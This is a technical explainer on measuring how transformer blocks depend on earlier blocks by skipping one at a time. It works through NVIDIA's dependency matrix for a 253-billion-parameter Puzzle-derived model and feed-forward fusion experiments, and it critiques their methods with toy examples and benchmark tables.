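# Measuring how transformer blocks depend on earlier blocks by removing one block at a time

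## What a transformer block adds, and what it means to remove one

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most of it is a stack of blocks, which many papers call layers, and every text passes through them in order. The blocks are alike in design, but each has its own learned weights. The design allows each block to build on the results of earlier blocks, but a block may not learn to do so in training. To find out whether it does, researchers take a trained model, remove one block, run the model again on the same text and measure how much the output of each later block changes. Repeating this for every block gives a table of numbers called the dependency map.

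Engineers could use such maps to find blocks that do not depend on each other's results and could therefore run at the same time. For researchers who study how models work internally, the maps offer evidence about whether a model with a hundred blocks computes in close to a hundred sequential steps.

### The residual stream and the block

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and 126 blocks and vectors of 16,384 numbers for the 405-billion-parameter version.

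Each block reads the tokens' vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. A token's running vector is called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It compares the stream to a communication channel because the stream does no processing itself and the layers interact only through what they add to it. A block's output stays in the stream unless a later block adds something that cancels it. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

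A block has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The feed-forward sublayer (FFN, also MLP) works on each token separately. If X is the table of all the streams, one row per token, then a block f does the following, in the notation of Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025), in *FFN Fusion*:

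g(X) = X + Attention(η₁(X))

f(X) = g(X) + FFN(η₂(g(X)))

Here η₁ and η₂ are normalization steps. The feed-forward sublayer reads the stream after attention has already added to it, so even inside one block there is an order. The block's contribution is everything it adds, its output minus its input:

h(X) = f(X) − X = Attention(η₁(X)) + FFN(η₂(g(X)))

Subtracting X matters because the output f(X) contains all of X, so the outputs of two neighbouring blocks tend to look alike even if their contributions have nothing in common.

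### Normalization

In these equations, η is applied only to each sublayer's input, not to the stream itself. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) calls this arrangement, known as pre-norm, the default in modern language models and gives GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), however, Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. A few recent models also replace the plain sum. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a scheme in which each sublayer's input is an average of earlier outputs with learned weights, and the 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version of it. In such a model, the difference between one block's input and the next one's also reflects the reweighting, so it no longer isolates what the block added.

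The usual normalization today is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor s:

RMSNorm(x) = (x / RMS(x)) ⊙ s, where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Doubling x also doubles RMS(x), so the normalized output is the same for x and 2x. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, but it removes the overall length in the same way. The forward computation of a pre-norm model therefore depends far more on the direction of the stream than on its scale, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out.

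The stream's length matters again when the sublayer adds its result. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the same update can turn a short stream much further than a long one. The stream also tends to lengthen with depth, because even an update at right angles to it makes it longer. A late block therefore has to add a longer vector than an early one to turn the stream by the same angle.

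Normalization complicates the removal of a block. Suppose a stream with two entries is (3, 4) when it reaches a later block, and that one earlier block contributed (0, 4) and everything else contributed (3, 0). The stream has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). Without the earlier block, the stream would be (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). The first entry that the later block receives rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the earlier block added nothing to that entry. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) shows this for the last normalization before the prediction, where a single scaling factor multiplies every term in the sum. That factor depends on the whole sum, so removing one term rescales all the others.

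If a block's contribution points in exactly the same direction as the stream at every token, it changes only the stream's length, so the next block's attention sublayer adds the same thing with or without it. The first sublayer affected by removing it is the next block's feed-forward sublayer. The stream is shorter without the contribution, so the attention output turns it by a larger angle, and the feed-forward sublayer's input has a different direction.

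### Skipping a block and measuring the change

Skipping a block means passing its input on unchanged, so its contribution is zero and all the later blocks run as usual on whatever now reaches them. This is also called identity ablation, zero ablation or dropping a layer. Some researchers instead replace the block with its average output. In either case, the model is not retrained afterwards.

Now pick a later block and a token. Write h for the block's contribution in the intact model and h̃ for its contribution after the skip. There are two common ways to compare them:

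cosine distance = 1 − (h · h̃) / (‖h‖ ‖h̃‖)

relative change = ‖h − h̃‖ / ‖h‖

The fraction in the upper line is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. Bercovich and colleagues use cosine distance; Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, use relative change. The two can give quite different pictures of the same event, as a few worked cases show:

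| What happens to the contribution | Cosine distance | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, half the length | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same direction, twice the length | 0 | 1 |
| Turns by 10 degrees, same length | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| Turns by 90 degrees, same length | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reverses, same length | 2 | 2 |

Cosine distance ignores changes in a contribution's length, which matter because a contribution that shrinks to half its length also turns the stream less. For small turns, cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, whereas relative change grows with the angle itself. If the length stays the same, a cosine distance of 0.01 corresponds to a relative change of about 0.14, so values in a cosine map and a relative-change map are not directly comparable.

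Entry (i, j) of the dependency map records how much skipping block i changes block j's contribution. Block 10 runs before block 11, so skipping block 11 cannot affect block 10, and the map is therefore a triangle. The diagonal is also empty, because a skipped block has no contribution to compare. For a model of 126 blocks, that leaves 7,875 pairs, which take one ordinary run and 125 runs with a skip for each text. The triangle holds for a single pass over a fixed text. When a model writes, each new token goes back in as input, so the last block can influence the first, but the maps don't measure this influence.

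For two neighbouring blocks, the change in an entry has a simple meaning. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, consider the difference

hⱼ(X + hᵢ(X)) − hⱼ(X)

which is what the later block j adds when block i has written to the stream, minus what it would add otherwise. If the difference is zero, the two blocks stand in sequence but compute independently. With normalization in between it will hardly ever be exactly zero, so the size is what counts. For blocks further apart, an entry takes in every route by which the change can arrive. If one skips block 5, block 6 receives a different stream and adds something different, and block 7 then receives both differences. This sum of direct and passed-on change is the total effect of block 5 on block 7.

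### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Measuring how much a block changes its own input takes the least compute. It needs only one ordinary run, and the change can be measured as the cosine distance between X and f(X) or as the length of the block's contribution divided by the length of the stream. Csordás and colleagues computed the length ratio for Llama 3.1 70B and found it fairly steady through the first half of the model, with a sharp drop near the middle and a rise in the last few blocks. People who want to shrink a model often use the cosine distance to choose which blocks to delete.

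To measure how much removing a block harms the model's predictions, researchers run the model again with that block skipped and compare its final accuracy or next-token probabilities with those of the full model. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single blocks and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, two families of small open language models. They report that the models kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token accuracy. Intervening on the first block ruined every model's predictions, while deleting or swapping middle blocks did little harm.

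A dependency map also uses the run with one block skipped, but it compares each later block's contribution in that run with its contribution in the full run. It is the only one of these measurements that concerns the relation between two blocks, so neither of the others can replace it.

A block's effects on the stream, on later blocks and on the answer can differ in size. A block may turn the stream by a tiny angle that later blocks amplify. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that one can build a transformer in which removing the block that changes its input least, by cosine distance, takes accuracy from perfect to zero. A block can also matter for the answer without mattering to any later block, since its contribution stays in the stream until it reaches the final matrix. Csordás and colleagues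 found something close to this in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping a block did little to later contributions but still disturbed the predictions about as much as skipping one in the first half. Later blocks may also change a great deal in a way that makes up for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. The map then shows a strong dependency even though the answer hardly changes. Lad and colleagues mention self-repair, along with redundancy, as a possible reason why the middle blocks are so robust.

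### Deleting blocks from image networks

Researchers were deleting blocks from trained networks before the transformer existed. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied residual networks, image classifiers in which each block adds its result to a running state, as a transformer block does. They trained one with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer network of the older VGG design, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

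Veit and colleagues found that deleting any single layer from the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a block made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that reduce the resolution of the image, in which case performance fell modestly. When they deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly, reaching around 0.2 with ten blocks deleted and becoming severe at twenty. The error also rose smoothly as they shuffled the order of the blocks more.

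Their explanation starts from writing the network out. With y₀ as the input and f₁, f₂ and f₃ as the contributions of three blocks, the output is

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

At each block the data can go through or go past, which makes 2³ = 8 paths here and 2⁵⁴ in the full network. Deleting a block removes half of these paths, whereas VGG has only one path and a deletion cuts it. Ten deletions still leave 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper incorrectly gives a millionth). Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths do not strongly depend on each other and behave like an ensemble of many shallower networks, some of which can be removed without much harm.

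They also had some evidence from training. Almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, came through paths only 5 to 17 blocks long. When they trained a new network on a random 23 of its 54 blocks at a time, so that long paths never occurred, its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%. A follow-up, *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), replaced depth with parallel branches. A 14-layer network with ten branches per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%.

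So great depth seems largely unnecessary for classifying small pictures. This is weaker evidence that the blocks are independent. The output splits into separate terms, one per path, only if every block is linear; Figliolia and Millidge write out the eight terms for three plain matrices. Real blocks are not linear. The third block receives a single sum, so its response to the first block's contribution can depend on the second's. Counting paths therefore reveals little about whether the blocks depend on each other.

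The deletion experiments have a different limit because they measure only test error. Error can stay low after a deletion whether the later blocks add the same things as before or all change and still produce the right label. Distinguishing these cases requires recording what the later blocks add with and without the earlier block, which Veit and colleagues did not do. Ten years later, Kim and Lim still treat it as an open question whether a trained transformer is a collection of "nearly independent refinements".

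## NVIDIA's dependency matrix for a 253-billion-parameter model

In March 2025, Bercovich and colleagues at NVIDIA measured how removing one block changes the contributions of later blocks in a language model with 253 billion parameters. The image-network experiments had not measured this. A model of this size runs on several processors that have to exchange results after every block, so using fewer, wider blocks reduces waiting. To make the model faster, the team looked for blocks that could run in parallel because none depended on the others' results. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025.

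Bercovich and colleagues call their dependency map a dependency matrix, M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between what block j adds in the intact model and what it adds with block i removed. They take a small entry as a sign that the two blocks are relatively independent, and a large one as a sign that block j has to run after block i.

### Computing the matrix

To compute M, one runs the intact model and stores what every block adds at every token. One then reruns the model, skipping one block at a time. Each rerun fills one row of the matrix, with the entries averaged over the text.

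The model has 126 blocks. Skipping block 80 changes nothing before block 80, so the run that skips it can start from the stored stream instead of from the text. Each entry then requires running one block once, and the whole matrix takes about as much computation as 64 ordinary passes over the text, instead of about 125. These counts are approximate because the blocks differ in size. Each stored contribution has 16,384 numbers per token at two bytes each, so all 126 need about 4 megabytes of memory per token, or 4 gigabytes for a text of a thousand tokens.

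Bercovich and colleagues took their texts from Distillation Mix, a collection of 224 billion tokens of source code, Wikipedia articles, books, news and other material from three public datasets. They do not state the number or length of the texts they used.

They also do not say how they combined the tokens. A block's contribution to a text is a table with one row per token, whereas cosine distance compares two single vectors. One can compute the distance at each token and average the results, or join all the rows into one long vector and compute the distance once. For example, in a text with two tokens, block j's contribution might have length 100 at the first token and stay the same after the skip, but have length 1 at the second and turn by 90 degrees. Averaging over tokens gives (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, but joining the rows gives about 0.0001, because the first row makes up nearly all of the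 long vector's length. Someone who repeats the measurement but combines the tokens differently could therefore get a rather different map from the same model.

### An example with three blocks

A toy model without normalization shows which dependencies M detects and which it misses. Its stream (x₁, x₂) starts as (1, 0). Block 1 adds (0, 1), block 2 adds (x₂, 1), and block 3 adds (0, 2x₁).

| | Intact | Block 1 skipped | Block 2 skipped |
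|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before block 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Block 2 adds | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | nothing |
| Stream before block 3 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Block 3 adds | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Final stream | (2, 6) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

Removing block 1 changes block 2's contribution from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The angle between these vectors is 45 degrees, so M₁₂ is 1 − 1/√2, or 0.29. Their difference has length 1 and the original vector has length √2, so the relative change is 0.71. Block 3's contribution shrinks from (0, 4) to (0, 2), a relative change of 0.5, but M₁₃ is 0 because the direction is the same. Block 3 reads only the first entry of the stream, and block 1 adds nothing to that entry, so block 1 affects block 3 only through block 2.

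M₂₃ is also 0, which suggests that block 3 doesn't depend on block 2, even though block 2 supplies half of the number that block 3 reads. An engineer who trusted this entry might run the two blocks in parallel. Both would then receive (1, 1), so block 3 would add (0, 2) instead of (0, 4). The final stream would be (2, 4) instead of (2, 6), a change in direction of about 8 degrees.

The same halving does no harm when block 1 is missing, because the stream that block 3 adds to has also halved, from (2, 2) to (1, 1). The final stream, (1, 3), points in the same direction as (2, 6), so a normalization step after block 3 would erase the difference. Whether a change in a contribution's length matters therefore depends on the stream it is added to, and M doesn't include the length of either. The exact zeros are a product of the toy model, since a contribution in a real model, with thousands of entries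 in each vector, will rarely shrink without also changing direction. M would still omit both lengths in a real model.

M can also make a change look more important than it is. Suppose that a block adds (0.01, 0) to a stream of length 100, and that after a skip it adds (0, 0.01) instead. The cosine distance is 1 because the two vectors are at right angles, but the stream differs by only about 0.00014 of its length. Relative change has the same problem. It is 1.41 here, because it also compares the change with the block's own small contribution. Only a comparison with the stream shows that the vector is tiny, and Bercovich and colleagues made that comparison in a separate measurement of every block.

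In an appendix, Bercovich and colleagues describe the entries as distances between a block's outputs, but their formula uses its contributions. In the example, block 2's outputs with and without block 1 are (2, 2) and (1, 1). The cosine distance between these outputs is 0, while the distance between the contributions is 0.29.

### Puzzle

The model in NVIDIA's map started as Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the instruction-following version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. An automated search then rebuilt many of its blocks. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes the search.

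For each block of a trained parent model, Puzzle considers replacing the attention sublayer with a lighter one or removing it, and replacing the feed-forward sublayer with a narrower one or removing it. It trains every replacement separately to reproduce the original part's output on the same input, a step called blockwise local distillation. Next, it puts one replacement at a time into the otherwise unchanged parent and scores how well the model still works. A mixed-integer program, a method for optimizing over either-or choices, then selects one version of each block to get the best total score within limits on memory and speed. Finally, Puzzle trains the assembled model as a whole to imitate its parent.

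Adding up the scores makes the search feasible, since there are too many combinations of replacements to test them all. It assumes that replacing one block does about the same damage whatever happens to the other blocks. The search therefore relied on blocks depending only weakly on each other before anyone had computed the dependency matrix.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, Bercovich and colleagues required a speedup of 1.5 times and a result that fit on both a server with eight NVIDIA H100 processors and a single newer B100. The search kept all 126 blocks but only about half of the attention sublayers. Blocks 66 to 115, counting from 0, have no attention, which leaves fifty feed-forward sublayers in a row. The narrowest feed-forward sublayer is a tenth as wide as the widest. The rebuilt model generated 63.38 tokens per second, up from the parent's 41.44, and scored 8.83 on MT-Bench,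 a test of conversation, compared with the parent's 9.06.

Bercovich and colleagues describe training the whole model only after merging some of its blocks, and the map shows the model before the merge. At that point, each replacement part had apparently learned to imitate a part of the parent, but the replacements had not yet been trained together. Since they had not adapted to each other, the dependencies between them should mostly be the parent's, copied more or less well.

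### What the colours mean

The published heatmap has a row for each skipped block and a column for each affected one. Dark blue marks weak dependencies and dark red strong ones. The colours follow the logarithm of M, so each tenfold increase takes up the same share of the colour range:

| Cosine distance | Angle | Relative change if the length stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.8° | 0.014 |
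| 0.001 | 2.6° | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 8.1° | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 26° | 0.45 |
| 1 | 90° | 1.41 |

A logarithmic scale shows differences among weak dependencies that a few much larger entries could hide on a linear scale. It also compresses differences among strong ones. Entries of 0.3 and 0.9 correspond to turns of 46 and 84 degrees, but they are only about half a step apart in the table, where each step is a factor of ten. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so a turn ten times as large raises the entry by two steps.

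A dark blue cell has a low value compared with the rest of its map, but it may still represent a measurable change. The same shade can represent different values in two maps if their colour scales cover different ranges.

### The rows of blocks 0 and 5

The rows for blocks 0 and 5 stand out most in the heatmap because they are dark red from end to end. Skipping either block strongly changes what every later block adds. Together the two rows hold 245 entries, about 3% of the map.

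Block 0 is the less surprising of the two. It is the first to process the embeddings, so removing it gives every later block a stream without its contribution, which none of them saw in training. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that interfering with the first block of much smaller models ruined their predictions.

A likely explanation for block 5 comes from *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024), a study of massive activations, which are a few entries of the stream that become enormously larger than the rest, typically at the first token. The study traced them to the feed-forward sublayer of a single early block. In both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B, this is the sixth block, which is block 5 in NVIDIA's numbering from 0. In the base model, the researchers set five rows to zero in each of two weight matrices of this sublayer, about 0.00004% of the model's parameters.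 The model's average perplexity on three collections of text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 3.61 to 1,134.77.

Once a massive activation is in the stream, it stays there almost until the last block. Later attention sublayers give a large share of their attention to the token that carries it, which researchers call an attention sink. Since a token's attention weights add up to one, losing the sink shifts that share to other tokens, which changes what the attention sublayers add throughout the text. This would colour the whole row red. Neither team draws the connection, and the search could have changed block 5. But the block numbers match, and a search that keeps the model working would probably preserve these weights.

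If this is right, skipping block 5 removes a constant that the rest of the model relies on, along with whatever else the block adds, so the row does not show that later blocks need information block 5 computed from the text. The constant is the massive activation that block 5 writes at the first token. It is the same every time because the first token has no earlier tokens to take information from and is usually the same marker in every text. One could separate the two effects by fixing block 5's contribution at the first token to its usual value and skipping the block only at the other tokens. If most of the red disappeared, the loss of the constant was responsible for it.

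### The diagonal band and the last blocks

In some parts of the map, values are higher along the diagonal, where the affected block comes right after the skipped one. Bercovich and colleagues interpret this to mean that each block there depends strongly on the one just before it, so these blocks are poor candidates for running in parallel.

For adjacent blocks, an entry reflects only the loss of the earlier block's contribution. For blocks further apart, a lower value could mean that the later block has less use for that contribution, that the missing vector is a smaller part of the stream because other blocks have added to it, or that some of the blocks in between have compensated for the loss. Any of these would produce a band of higher values near the diagonal.

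Near the end of the model, some blocks again depend more strongly on earlier ones. Bercovich and colleagues call them "global sinks" (unrelated to attention sinks) and suggest that they gather information from many earlier blocks. Such a block should have a red column in the map that reaches far up towards the early rows. But the pattern they describe is near the bottom-right corner, where the skipped blocks are also late, so red cells there mainly show that the last blocks depend on each other. The model's design may also contribute, because block 116 is the first in fifty blocks with an attention sublayer and so the first that can pick up changes accumulated in other tokens' streams.

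### The blue region

Blocks 66 to 115, the ones without attention, form a region of consistently low values in the map. It covers 1,225 pairs, or about 16% of the total. NVIDIA's engineers wanted this result, and they chose the blocks to merge from this region.

Bercovich and colleagues attribute the low values to the removal of attention. Removing it should matter because a block with attention can respond to a skip through both the changed stream of its own token and the changed streams of earlier tokens. Without attention, only the token's own stream can carry the change, so no token's stream affects another's in any of the fifty blocks.

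The entries of M in this region may also be low because the contributions are small. They are shorter relative to the stream than elsewhere in the model, and in every block they are nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine distance of around 0.95. If such a contribution is a tenth as long as the stream, leaving it out turns the next block's input by less than 6 degrees. Bercovich and colleagues argue that these blocks tolerate small changes of direction, assuming that a feed-forward sublayer gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If that assumption holds, the entries would be low even if every block made full use of its input.

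The red rows support this second explanation. Skipping block 0 or block 5 strongly changes the contributions of blocks 66 to 115 too, so these blocks are sensitive to large changes in the stream. The low values among them are probably due more to how little each block changes the stream than to insensitivity to their input.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern the search created. Puzzle tends to remove attention where the parent can best do without it, so it may have removed it from blocks that already depended little on each other. Bercovich and colleagues also mapped a 49-billion-parameter model and found weaker dependencies among its blocks without attention than among its full blocks. But Puzzle had made that model too, from Llama 3.1 70B, so the second map has the same problem. A map of the original 405-billion-parameter parent would show whether blocks 66 to 115 were blue before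 Puzzle removed their attention. They may have been, at least in part, since Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a block in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, which has all its attention, had little effect on the contributions of later blocks.

Even a perfectly blue region would not show whether its blocks can all run side by side, because every entry of M comes from removing a single block. When many blocks run side by side, the last one loses the contributions of all the others at once. Suppose again that each contribution is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it and to the other contributions. Leaving out one contribution turns the stream by 5.7 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.005, while leaving out ten turns it by about 18 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.047, which is more than nine times as large. If the ten contributions point in similar directions, the turn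 is larger still.

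## Running blocks side by side to test the map

If blocks barely depend on one another, giving them all the same input should do little harm. In a parallel run, every block in a group receives the stream as it stood before the group, and the model then adds up everything they produce. For two neighbouring blocks with contributions h₁ and h₂, the possibilities are:

in order: X + h₁(X) + h₂(X + h₁(X))

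in parallel: X + h₁(X) + h₂(X)

with the earlier block removed: X + h₂(X)

The later block adds h₂(X) both when the two blocks run in parallel and when the earlier block is removed, so its contribution changes by the same amount in both cases. But removing the earlier block also takes h₁(X) out of the stream, so all the following blocks and the final prediction lose it too. The parallel run keeps h₁(X) in the stream and loses only the later block's response to it.

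For two neighbouring blocks, the entry in the dependency map measures exactly how running them in parallel changes the later block. The match is looser in longer groups because a block loses several contributions at once. Entries for distant blocks also include changes passed on through the blocks between them, whereas blocks running in parallel pass nothing to each other. An engineer can use the map to pick promising groups but has to run the model with those blocks in parallel to measure the loss in performance.

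### Joining feed-forward sublayers

Bercovich and colleagues started with the blocks that have no attention, because these can run in parallel without any special software. Their feed-forward sublayers have the form

FFN(x) = W₃(σ(W₂x) ⊙ W₁x)

where x is one token's normalized stream and σ is a fixed function applied to each entry. The matrices W₁ and W₂ turn x into two long lists of numbers, which the sublayer multiplies entry by entry. Each product then scales one column of W₃, and the sum of the scaled columns is the output.

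Each product depends only on x, one row of W₁ and one row of W₂, so two sublayers with the same input can be merged into one that computes all their products. Suppose one sublayer has two products and its neighbour has three. Stacking their W₁ matrices gives a matrix with five rows, as does stacking their W₂ matrices. Placing their W₃ matrices side by side gives a matrix with five columns. The merged sublayer computes all five products and adds up five scaled columns, which gives exactly the sum of the two original outputs. Bercovich and colleagues prove this for any number of sublayers and call the operation FFN fusion.

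Joining the matrices adds no error, so the error comes from changing the inputs. Most of that change comes from the missing contributions, but normalization may add to it. Each block has its own learned factors s, but the formula for the fused sublayer applies the last block's factors to the whole group. Multiplying each block's factors into its own W₁ and W₂ beforehand would avoid this. The paper uses this rewriting in a later argument but doesn't say whether the team did it before fusing.

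The wide sublayer has as many weights as the separate sublayers combined and does as much arithmetic. It saves time because the processors exchange results once instead of after every sublayer, and because they work more efficiently on large matrices than on small ones.

### Forty-nine sublayers in the 253-billion-parameter model

Bercovich and colleagues fused 49 of the 50 consecutive feed-forward sublayers in the blue region of their map. They fused them in four groups (blocks 66 to 73, 74 to 85, 86 to 100 and 101 to 114), which shortened the model from 126 blocks to 81. Processor memory limited the size of each group.

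They measured the damage with two tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before fusion | 84.23 | 8.83 |
| After fusion, no retraining | 82.76 | 8.35 |
| After fusion and retraining | 85.17 | 9.10 |

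A loss of 1.5 points on MMLU is small, given that some sublayers no longer receive the output of up to fourteen predecessors. Generation sped up from 63.38 to 70.92 tokens per second. The result supports the map for the region as a whole. It doesn't test individual entries, because the team fused nearly everything in the region and didn't fuse a similar stretch with higher entries for comparison.

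During retraining, the fused model learned to imitate the original 405-billion-parameter model on about 65 billion tokens. Its scores afterwards are encouraging for anyone who wants a fast model, but they are weak evidence about the map, because the sublayers could adapt to their new inputs during training and need not have been independent before. Bercovich and colleagues also don't report training the unfused model for the same length of time, and it might have scored even higher.

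### How far fusion can go in the 49-billion-parameter model

The smaller model, which Puzzle made from Llama 3.1 70B, has two stretches without attention, blocks 42 to 51 and blocks 53 to 70. Bercovich and colleagues left out the last sublayer of each stretch and fused the other 26 into progressively fewer, wider sublayers, without retraining. Their combined score is the average of MMLU and ten times MT-Bench.

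| Sublayers left out of 26 | MMLU | MT-Bench | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (no fusion) | 80.73 | 8.87 | 84.71 |
| 12 | 80.64 | 8.72 | 83.92 |
| 6 | 80.29 | 8.54 | 82.84 |
| 3 | 80.39 | 8.30 | 81.69 |
| 2 | 79.98 | 8.25 | 81.24 |

MMLU scores hardly change even when seventeen sublayers share one input, but MT-Bench scores fall at every step, possibly because MMLU needs only a single choice, while in MT-Bench's longer answers each slightly worse token goes back into the model as input. Using MMLU alone would therefore overstate how independent the sublayers are. After another 25 billion tokens of retraining, the version with three wide sublayers scored 80.56 on MMLU and 9.00 on MT-Bench.

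The team also deleted sublayers from the same stretches, starting with those that Puzzle had scored as least important. Deleting 15 cut the response time by 7.5% and the combined score by 5%. Deleting 20 cut the time by 11% and the score by 8.7%. Fusing 26 sublayers into three cut the time by 10% and the score by 3.5%, which is about the same gain in speed as deleting 20, with less than half the drop in score. The sublayers' contributions evidently matter for the answer, even if the other sublayers in the group can work without them.

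Including the last sublayer of a stretch in the fused group was more harmful. Fusing blocks 53 to 69 gave an MT-Bench score of 8.49, but shifting the group by one, to blocks 54 to 70, gave 8.12. When only the shorter stretch was fused, the same shift made little difference (8.39 for blocks 42 to 50, 8.42 for 43 to 51). But with both stretches fused, adding block 51 to its group lowered the score from 8.25 to 7.64, and adding block 70 as well lowered it to 7.30. Bercovich and colleagues concluded that the last sublayer of each stretch is uniquely important, and they left out block 115 of the larger model for the same reason.

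However, when they fused only blocks 63 to 70, which include the sensitive block 70, the combined score was 84.00. When they fused blocks 53 to 60, an equally long group without a last sublayer, it was 83.24. So block 70 seems to work without seven of its predecessors but not without sixteen. If it depends on many earlier blocks jointly but not very much on any one of them, a map made by removing one block at a time could easily miss that dependence.

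### Reversing the order

Bercovich and colleagues also ran some groups backwards, with the last sublayer first. The combined scores came out almost the same as for fusion:

| Blocks | Fused | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 42–49 | 83.74 | 83.52 |
| 53–60 | 83.24 | 83.25 |
| 63–67 | 84.22 | 84.10 |
| 63–70 | 84.00 | 83.88 |

They take this as further evidence that these sublayers are not sensitive to small changes in their input. However, blocks can depend on each other even when their order doesn't matter. Suppose the stream is a single number, 1, and two identical blocks each add half of whatever they receive. When the blocks run in sequence, the stream goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. If they run in parallel instead, each adds 0.5 and the result is 2. The later block therefore depends on the earlier one for a third of what it adds in sequence, but swapping the blocks doesn't reveal this because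 they are identical.

Conversely, suppose the later block reads nothing the earlier one writes, but writes to an entry of the stream that the earlier one reads. Running them in parallel is then harmless, but reversing them gives the earlier block an input it would never normally receive.

*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) derives the general rule for two small updates, A and Φ, where A normally runs first. Running them in parallel causes an error of approximately DΦ·A, which is how much Φ changes when its input moves by A. Reversing their order changes the result by approximately DΦ·A − DA·Φ. These two terms can cancel even when both are large, so reversal is a poor substitute for the parallel run. When the parallel run and the reversal both do little damage, as in the 49-billion-parameter model, both terms are probably small, but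 the parallel run alone already tests DΦ·A, the term that the map is about.

### Whole blocks with attention

Complete blocks can't be fused by joining their matrices, because each feed-forward sublayer must receive the output of its own attention sublayer. Each block in a group could still run on its own set of processors. The standard software for running large models did not support this, so Bercovich and colleagues measured only the arrangement's accuracy, not its speed.

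Here they used the entries of the map directly. They considered every run of four consecutive blocks in the 49-billion-parameter model, leaving out blocks without attention. Four blocks have six entries among them. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available group each time and never reconsiders:

1. For each run of four, find the largest of its six entries, and choose the run where this is smallest.
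2. If several runs tie, choose the one whose entries have the smallest sum.
3. Run the chosen four blocks in parallel, discard all runs that overlap with them, and start again.

Groups are ranked by their largest entry before their sum because a single strong dependency can make a group unsuitable for running side by side, even if its other entries are low. Ties in the largest entry are common because overlapping runs often share the same one.

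| Groups in parallel | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.73 | 8.87 |
| 38–41 | 80.51 | 8.67 |
| 38–41, 71–74 | 80.04 | 8.67 |
| 38–41, 71–74, 32–35 | 77.86 | 8.20 |
| 38–41, 71–74, 32–35, 26–29 | 56.12 | 6.62 |

The groups lowered the MMLU score by 0.2, 0.5, 2.2 and 21.7 points, in the order the procedure chose them. If the map is good, the losses should increase in this way. But the team added each group on top of the earlier ones, so the large final drop may come from the combination rather than from blocks 26 to 29 alone. They also didn't test groups chosen at random or by a simpler rule. Choosing later blocks first would have produced nearly the same order, with only the first two groups swapped. To show that the map is worth computing, the team would need a case where its choice differs from that rule's and works better.

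Attention clearly affects how well blocks run in parallel. Running seventeen feed-forward sublayers on the same input lowered MMLU by 0.16 points, while doing this with the third group of four whole blocks lowered it by more than ten times as much. As expected from this result, the map has higher entries among the whole blocks. Whole blocks also turn the stream further than blocks without attention, which by itself would make them harder to run in parallel.

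### Shuffled and parallel blocks in Llama 2 7B

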